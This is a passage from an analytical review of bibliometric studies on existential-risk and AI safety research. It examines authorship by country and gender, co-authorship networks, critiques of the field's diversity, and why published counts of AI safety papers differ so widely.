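| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| Southern and Southeast Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper with authors in several places counts once for each place. If Sundaram and Mani added the American and British shares to get 64.8%, they counted papers with authors in both countries twice, and the share with an author in at least one of the two is lower. There are at most 586 documents, so Africa's share is about six papers.

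Both studies searched for the same two English phrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither search would find a Spanish paper on *riesgo existencial* unless it also had an English abstract, and the French literature on collapse uses its own terms. The true imbalance is probably somewhat smaller than the studies found, but a multilingual search would probably still find one, because the main centres and nearly all the conferences have been in Britain or the United States, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to enter the field.

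Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists a graduate school of "human survivability" at Kyoto University and a centre for philosophy and the future of humanity at Peking University among the institutes mainly devoted to them. Perhaps they meant that neither institute uses the field's terms in its name. A search using the field's English terms could easily miss such places.

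### Guessing gender from first names

About 75% of the authors in the 2025 review are men. The share is about 85% in the food cluster, and men also heavily outnumber women in Foundations, AI and risk management. Only the pandemics and biotechnology clusters are close to evenly balanced.

These figures come from gender-guesser, a program that looks up first names in a list. It can't classify initials, has trouble with names that both men and women use, and has no category for people who are neither men nor women. Jehn and colleagues argue that these limitations don't matter much because they report only totals, but that is true only of errors that cancel out, and some may not.

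If the program classifies 800 of 1,000 authors and finds 600 men and 200 women, it will report 75% men. The true share could be anywhere from 60%, if the other 200 are all women, to 80%, if they are all men. Wrong guesses can also make the share of men look too low. If 78% of authors are men and the program misclassifies one person in 20 of each gender, it will report about 75%, because there are more men to mistake for women than women to mistake for men. The review's description of its method doesn't cover unclassified names. It also doesn't specify whether someone with ten papers counts once or ten times, which matters when the most prolific authors are all men.

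None of these problems is likely to hide an even split between male and female authors. Most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" only loosely, so including them may make the field look more balanced than it is. If 15% of the authors were in that cluster and half of those were women, men would make up about 79% of the remaining authors.

None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman, and only one of the 25 in the TERRA ranking is, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. Jehn argued in the comments on the ranking that one in 25 was very unlikely to be chance. That is certainly right if half the field's authors are women. If a quarter are, ten names drawn at random would include no women about 6% of the time, and if 15% are, as in the food cluster, about 20% of the time. The top ten therefore adds little to the overall figures. Having at most one woman among 25 is stronger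 evidence, because it would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time if a quarter of authors are women and 9% if 15% are. Even these probabilities assume that the names are independent, but several of the men write papers together.

Another commenter objected that the list is weak evidence of women's contributions because it leaves out people who publish outside journals, such as Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, responded by counting staff on organisations' websites, which avoids that problem.

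| Group, August 2023 | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, research staff | 2 | 12 |
| CSER, research staff | 5 | 28 |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance and existential security teams | 4 | 18 |
| Open Philanthropy, AI and biosecurity staff | 1 | 11 |
| All four | 12 | 69 |

That is 17% women, a lower share than among the 2025 review's authors. When Futerman added CSER's former researchers, the centre's figure rose to 15 women out of 44, so ten of the 16 former researchers were women. CSER may therefore have had more trouble keeping women than hiring them, two problems that publication counts can't distinguish. However, the numbers are small and the list of former staff may be incomplete.

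Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the field's roots in male-dominated disciplines, biased professional networks, stereotypes, the difficulty of combining research with family life, and a lack of female role models. These explanations are reasonable, but the review doesn't test them. *The woman's researcher tale* (González-Salmón, Chinchilla-Rodríguez and Robinson-Garcia, 2024) criticises bibliometric research on gender in general for relying too much on description. A useful next step would be to compare the gender balance of each cluster with that of the discipline its authors come from. If 85% of engineers who publish on food technology are men, the food cluster's imbalance comes from that discipline, but if the figure is 65%, something in existential-risk research itself is probably keeping women out.

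### Who writes with whom

Showing who writes with whom requires a co-authorship network, because neither paper counts nor the 2025 review's map of shared references can show this. *What holds AI safety together?* presents such a network for 200 papers on AI safety, but nobody appears to have published one for existential-risk research as a whole.

The table lists a few publications from the 2025 review's references and shows which members of the TERRA top 25 each one links. These examples suggest what such a network might look like.

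| Publication | Members of the top 25 |
|---|---|
| The book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 (as editors) | Bostrom, Ćirković |
| Paper on geoengineering and the collapse of society, 2013 | Baum, Haqq-Misra |
| Paper on making the food supply resilient, 2015 | Baum, Denkenberger, Pearce, Robock |
| Paper on an AI arms race, 2016 | Armstrong, Bostrom |
| Paper on civilisation's long-term trajectories, 2019 | Armstrong, Baum, Häggström, Sandberg, Torres, Turchin, Yampolskiy |
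| Paper on climate change and catastrophic risk, 2021 | Kemp, Torres |

These six publications are enough to connect 14 of the 25 people, directly or through others. Baum links the food researchers to the theorists, but the two groups would remain connected without him, because Alexey Turchin and Denkenberger co-wrote a paper on AI catastrophes. These connections do not mean that the people work together regularly. Co-editing a book is a looser tie than co-writing a paper, and the 2019 paper has 14 authors, so some of its 91 pairs of co-authors may have hardly spoken.

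A full network would show how many separate teams make up the food cluster's small group of authors. It would also show whether people outside Britain and the United States publish with the main centres or independently of them, and whether women are as likely as men to join the most productive teams. Repeating the analysis over several years could show whether collaborations from the Future of Humanity Institute continued after it closed.

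### Does a small community narrow the field?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field's narrow membership affects its ideas. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. They call it elitist because its members are not representative of the people whose future they hope to influence. Most of the field was based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few very rich donors.

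They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the transhumanism and utilitarianism behind Bostrom's notion of potential with the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They believe few people hold all three positions. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the wider group that includes utilitarians. Yet the combination shapes the field's best-known definitions. If an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach technological maturity, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress counts as one, just as extinction in a nuclear war does.

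Cremer and Kemp think the same outlook narrows the field's methods. In their view, researchers who assume that technological progress is inevitable tend to study hazards one at a time, pay less attention to why societies are vulnerable, and recommend research on safe AI before considering whether to halt AI development. Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of extinction from the ethics of what humanity should become, recruit people with different values, and put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

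One argument for diversity among existential-risk researchers draws on mathematical models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group of individually better ones. In those models, members can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, but existential-risk researchers often can't, because nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome. A varied group might still notice more possibilities, but the models don't show that it would settle on the right one.

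In a later post about the paper's reception, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp report that some readers rejected the diagnosis, saying that the community was already very diverse in its thinking, that it welcomed criticism, and that there was no techno-utopian approach. *An Anthology of Global Risk* accepts that transhumanists first brought the field together but says that later arrivals enlarged and diversified it. It still describes a shared commitment to judging actions by their consequences and expressing beliefs as probabilities.

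Others in the field largely agreed with the criticism. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard, 2022) includes a question about the field's diversity but gives no definitive answer. In 2023 eighteen researchers, including Jehn and the Future of Humanity Institute's Anders Sandberg, signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), which concedes that the field does not yet have the pluralism it needs. The signatories think it prudent to pursue several approaches at once because evidence is so sparse. They admit that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

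The sharpest objection in the comments on the statement was that it did not say which differences to welcome. One critic pointed out that supporters of Donald Trump were also under-represented, and suspected that "diversity" really meant moving towards the political left. Futerman, the statement's principal author, denied this but accepted that it was hard to say where the limits should be. The critic has a point, because a call for more variety gives little guidance unless it specifies what is missing. The statement is more specific about disciplines, and names anthropology, archaeology, sociology and political science among those the field neglects.

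The publication data support Cremer and Kemp's claims about geography and gender, but give less support to their claim that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. Only a few of the 25 people in the TERRA ranking are philosophers, while at least seven study the atmosphere, planets or space. Baum, the most prolific author on general questions, has taken positions quite different from techno-utopianism. He defined global catastrophe in terms of damage to civilisation and has argued that concern for people alive now justifies most precautions.

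Cremer and Kemp could answer that influence matters more than output. Two of the three researchers whom the 2025 review calls most influential, Bostrom and Toby Ord, are philosophers. Cremer and Kemp point out that two of Bostrom's papers had a combined 1,046 citations in May 2021, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and much of the gap exists because Bostrom's papers are older. The ratio falls from about 44 to one to about five to one when citations are counted per paper and per year since publication. Citing a paper also doesn't imply agreeing with it, as Cremer and Kemp's references to Bostrom show.

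Counting authors' names and addresses cannot show whether a more varied group would have chosen different definitions. A study could get closer by sampling papers, recording how each defines existential risk and which remedies it considers, and comparing authors inside and outside the four centres. It would need to compare authors within the same discipline, since a philosopher and an engineer may differ for reasons unrelated to where they work. People from outside the field should classify some of the papers, because even the evidence on the field's narrowness comes largely from a few people at one centre. Kemp co-wrote both *Democratising Risk* and the 2025 review, and Lalitha Sundaram co-wrote *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, the 2025 review and the Scopus count.

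## Research on AI risk and work published outside journals

Research on AI risk is the hardest part of the field to count. Much of it appears on forums, AI companies' websites and preprint servers, which journal catalogues cover poorly, and many researchers never use the phrase "existential risk". AI is still the largest cluster in the 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues, but the documents they found are probably a small part of the writing on the dangers of AI.

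Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers and found that 37% of those on AI safety described no harm. For example, a team that invents a way to read a language model's internal calculations may hope that the method will one day expose a model that is deceiving its users, but the abstract only has to describe the method. A search of titles and abstracts for "existential risk" would find few, if any, of the safety papers whose abstracts describe no harm.

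Preprints are also a large part of the literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Of the 112 studies in the review, 40 were journal articles, 31 were conference papers and 35 were preprints on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. A search limited to journals would have found little more than a third of the studies. The reviewers also added seven works by hand because several used older terms and some were not in the databases they had searched.

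### Collecting forum posts alongside papers

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to collect the scattered research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They collected posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, arXiv papers, newsletters, blogs, books and transcripts. They did not report how much of this material had appeared in academic venues, but a catalogue of journals and conferences would have missed the forum posts, newsletters and blogs.

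Kirchner and colleagues grouped the articles by the similarity of their text, without predefined categories. They found five clusters and named them agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Grouping by text suits this material better than bibliographic coupling because many forum posts have no formal reference list.

They also trained a classifier to recognise alignment research. Alignment papers are a tiny fraction of arXiv, so even a fairly accurate classifier could return many false hits if someone ran it on the whole server.

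Volunteers at Stampy, a project that answers questions about AI safety, have since taken over the collection. *AI Alignment Literature*, a blog post from September 2022, describes a plan to make it searchable. The collection's successor, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, has 14,271 items. It covers arXiv papers, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, video channels, and websites such as those of OpenAI and DeepMind.

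That figure includes introductory readings and Stampy's own answers to common questions as well as research papers, and it depends on which websites the volunteers chose to copy. The volunteers warn that the dataset's LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. A dataset built from forums may therefore exaggerate how much AI safety researchers write about extinction, while one built from conference papers may understate it.

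### How many AI safety papers there are

The largest counts of AI safety papers come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO classifies a paper as AI safety research if it is mainly about ensuring that AI systems work as intended in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability and robustness (how well a system handles unfamiliar or misleading inputs), as well as alignment. A study of why a car's camera misreads road signs in fog could qualify.

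ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles using this definition. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. ETO used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO calls the results estimates because the definition leaves room for disagreement and the classifier makes mistakes.

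According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312%, or slightly more than fourfold, but safety was still only about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period to 2019–2024. The new total and share follow approximately from other published figures. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of them, and the nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine were roughly 10% of all AI research:

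AI safety articles: 11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,000

all AI articles: 200,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 2,000,000

safety's share: 56,000 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 3%

ETO's data changed between analyses, so the rise from 45,000 to 56,000 articles cannot be treated as growth. In the earlier data, 30% of the articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The later period replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, yet it has about 1,700 fewer American articles. The American share of highly cited articles also fell, from 58% in ETO's first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, to 44% in the second and 30% in the third. The last two periods share five of their six years, so changes in the data, which included better records of authors' affiliations, must explain most of the drop between them.

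ETO's list of companies is another sign of how broad the definition is. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, although both were founded with AI safety as a stated aim. They have fewer researchers than Google or Microsoft, and they publish a good deal of work on their own websites, where a database of academic articles can easily miss it.

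Silva and Oduro used a much narrower definition, limited to research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. They started with 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. One language model screened all the abstracts, and another checked whether safety was at least as important as the other goals of each paper that passed. This left 2,182 safety papers. The annual count rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the year's accepted papers.

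The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, then more than doubled in 2025. ETO's figures end in 2024, so they exclude 2025, the busiest year. The second check was the least reliable step in Silva and Oduro's method. A different language model gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could have been due to chance because most papers passed the check. A person who reviewed 34 of the disagreements agreed with the original model on 29.

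Applying two definitions to the same papers is the clearest test of how much definitions matter. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified papers from many of the conferences that Silva and Oduro later covered. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety and sorted them again.

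| Silva and Oduro's category | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 27% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31% |
| General machine learning | 32% |
| AI ethics | 10% |

Only about 510 of the 1,882 papers therefore met the narrower definition. Conversely, only about 680 of the 3,172 safety papers that passed Silva and Oduro's first screening appear among Roytburg and Miller's matched papers in any category, so even studies with similar totals can be counting largely different papers. Some of the missing papers come from two large 2025 conferences whose proceedings Roytburg and Miller did not yet have, but their keywords must have missed others.

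### Who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in collaboration. In their account, AI safety researchers worry about loss of control and existential risk, while AI ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination. Ethics researchers commonly object that focusing on speculative catastrophes diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming, while safety researchers object that calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering.

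The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. Keywords reduced these to 11,831, and a language model reduced them further to 6,442. The study classified papers as "pure" safety or ethics if they matched keywords from only one list and "mixed" if they matched both, and it classified authors in the same way. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. The network contained the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

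Their main measure was homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people in the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can exceed both of the others because a link between the groups lowers each group's percentage but counts only once in the total. If there were 1,000 links among safety researchers, the published percentages would imply about 773 among ethics researchers and 361 between the two groups:

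safety: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 361) = 73.5%

ethics: 773 ÷ (773 + 361) = 68.2%

overall: (1,000 + 773) ÷ (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1%

This calculation excludes mixed authors. It reproduces the overall figure exactly, and it also works for the percentages Roytburg and Miller published after removing 100 or 200 authors, so they evidently left out every link that involves a mixed author. The paper presents 83.1% as the share of all collaboration that stays within one group, but it can't be, because mixed authors make up 51% of the network. The figure does show a real divide between specialists in the two subjects, who seldom write with each other. If they chose co-authors regardless of subject, only about half of the links among specialists would stay within a group.

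The mixed group is probably too large. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper that uses either word can count as mixed. A better classification might move many mixed authors into the ethics group, but the effect on the homophily figures is hard to predict.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few authors link safety researchers to ethics researchers. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88%. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 53% of the chains and the top 5% on 86%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's general shape, in which a few very prolific people connect almost everybody.

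The same comparison weakens their claim that the links are unusually fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share of the chains fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in the network with shuffled labels.

Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5% expected if the field labels were assigned at random, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Two ethics researchers chosen at random are thus slightly less likely to be connected this way than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. Ethics seems to be a loose collection of small groups as well as a separate community.

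Roytburg and Miller recommend shared conferences and joint research programmes, and propose benchmarks that test safety and fairness together. According to Silva and Oduro, about two thirds of ethics papers already appear at the machine-learning and language conferences that publish 97% of safety papers, so sharing a conference has evidently not been enough to get the two fields to collaborate. Joint projects or benchmarks would give researchers a more direct reason to work together.

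The two groups also describe harm differently. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and that no safety abstract names Black communities. They argue that the usual definition of safety leaves racial harm to other fields. They acknowledge that the definition accounts for part of this result, because it assigns most research on social bias to ethics. They therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, regardless of category, and found that only three of 254 papers on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

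Neither study covers forums or preprints. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because these lack peer review, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and a complete search would be impractical. Their result therefore describes people who publish at conferences. Existential-risk researchers who write mainly on forums could be either more or less isolated from AI ethics than those who publish at conferences.

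### Why the totals differ so much

If the AI cluster makes up its usual share of about a quarter of the 1,105 documents in the 2025 review, it has roughly 280 documents. ETO's total is about 200 times that number.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles on making AI systems work as intended | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers that match only safety keywords | 2020–2025 | 2,874 |
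| Silva and Oduro | Conference papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Jehn and colleagues, AI cluster | Documents that use one of two phrases and share references with the field | Up to July 2024 | About 280 |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. ETO's figure measures how much research is meant to make AI reliable and harmless in general, while the AI cluster counts documents that discuss AI in the language of existential or global catastrophic risk. A paper on bias in credit scoring, for example, belongs in ETO's count but would not be expected in the AI cluster.

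The smaller set is only partly contained in the larger one. ETO normally excludes research agendas, philosophical arguments about what is ethical, and papers on indirect effects, such as how widespread AI might destabilise governments. Jehn and colleagues found many such papers in the AI cluster, including debates about whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration or legal personhood, and work by Sotala and Gloor on futures in which most people survive but suffer greatly. Adding the two totals would therefore double-count fewer papers than if the larger set contained all of the smaller one.

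Silva and Oduro also found that conference papers rarely deal directly with catastrophe. Interpretability (studying how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, a tenth of the size of the AI cluster, were mainly about deception by AI systems, keeping control of untrustworthy ones, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. But each paper was counted under only one main subject, so the 28 exclude interpretability papers meant to help detect deception. The count also omits workshops, journals and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears.

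Counting papers more broadly for one hazard than for others can also distort comparisons between them. Adding Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers to the 2025 review's dataset would raise AI's share from a quarter to about three quarters, assuming no overlap. A fair comparison would also include technical work on vaccines, arms control and crop failure that never mentions global catastrophe, which would lower AI's share again.

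### Moving forum work into journals or preprint servers

Kirchner and colleagues write that alignment researchers publish in many places because it lets them exchange ideas quickly, but that this makes the literature opaque and hard for newcomers to enter. Publishing in journals would make the work easier to find and give it a permanent record. Reviewers from outside the community might also question assumptions that forum readers share.

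Formally publishing posts would also improve maps of the field. Each published version would have its own catalogue record, which would restore references that OpenAlex now drops.

The strongest argument against journals is that they are slow. Review can take months, and the AI system a paper describes may be out of date by then, whereas forum readers can point out an error the same day. Many posts are also too short or tentative to be worth turning into a formal paper, which would waste the author's time without improving the idea.

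It is also unclear where theoretical work would be published. ETO notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025 at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied. The number of these papers hardly changed, from about six to about eight, while experimental work on language models grew enormously. If forum writers had to publish at such conferences to be noticed, they might drop the conceptual questions that are hardest to discuss outside the forums.

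A preprint server avoids most of the delay and still provides a stable record, an abstract and a reference list. However, counts limited to peer-reviewed papers, such as Roytburg and Miller's, would still exclude preprints, and somebody would have to turn each post into a paper. That effort seems worthwhile only for the few posts that other researchers keep citing.

Catalogues could also include forum posts. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* already records each post's author, date and full text, and has fields for votes and comments. If its volunteers also extracted the links between posts and papers, researchers could map both together without asking anyone to publish differently. A map of who draws on whom doesn't need the votes, which would be a poor substitute for peer review because they come from the same community as the authors.
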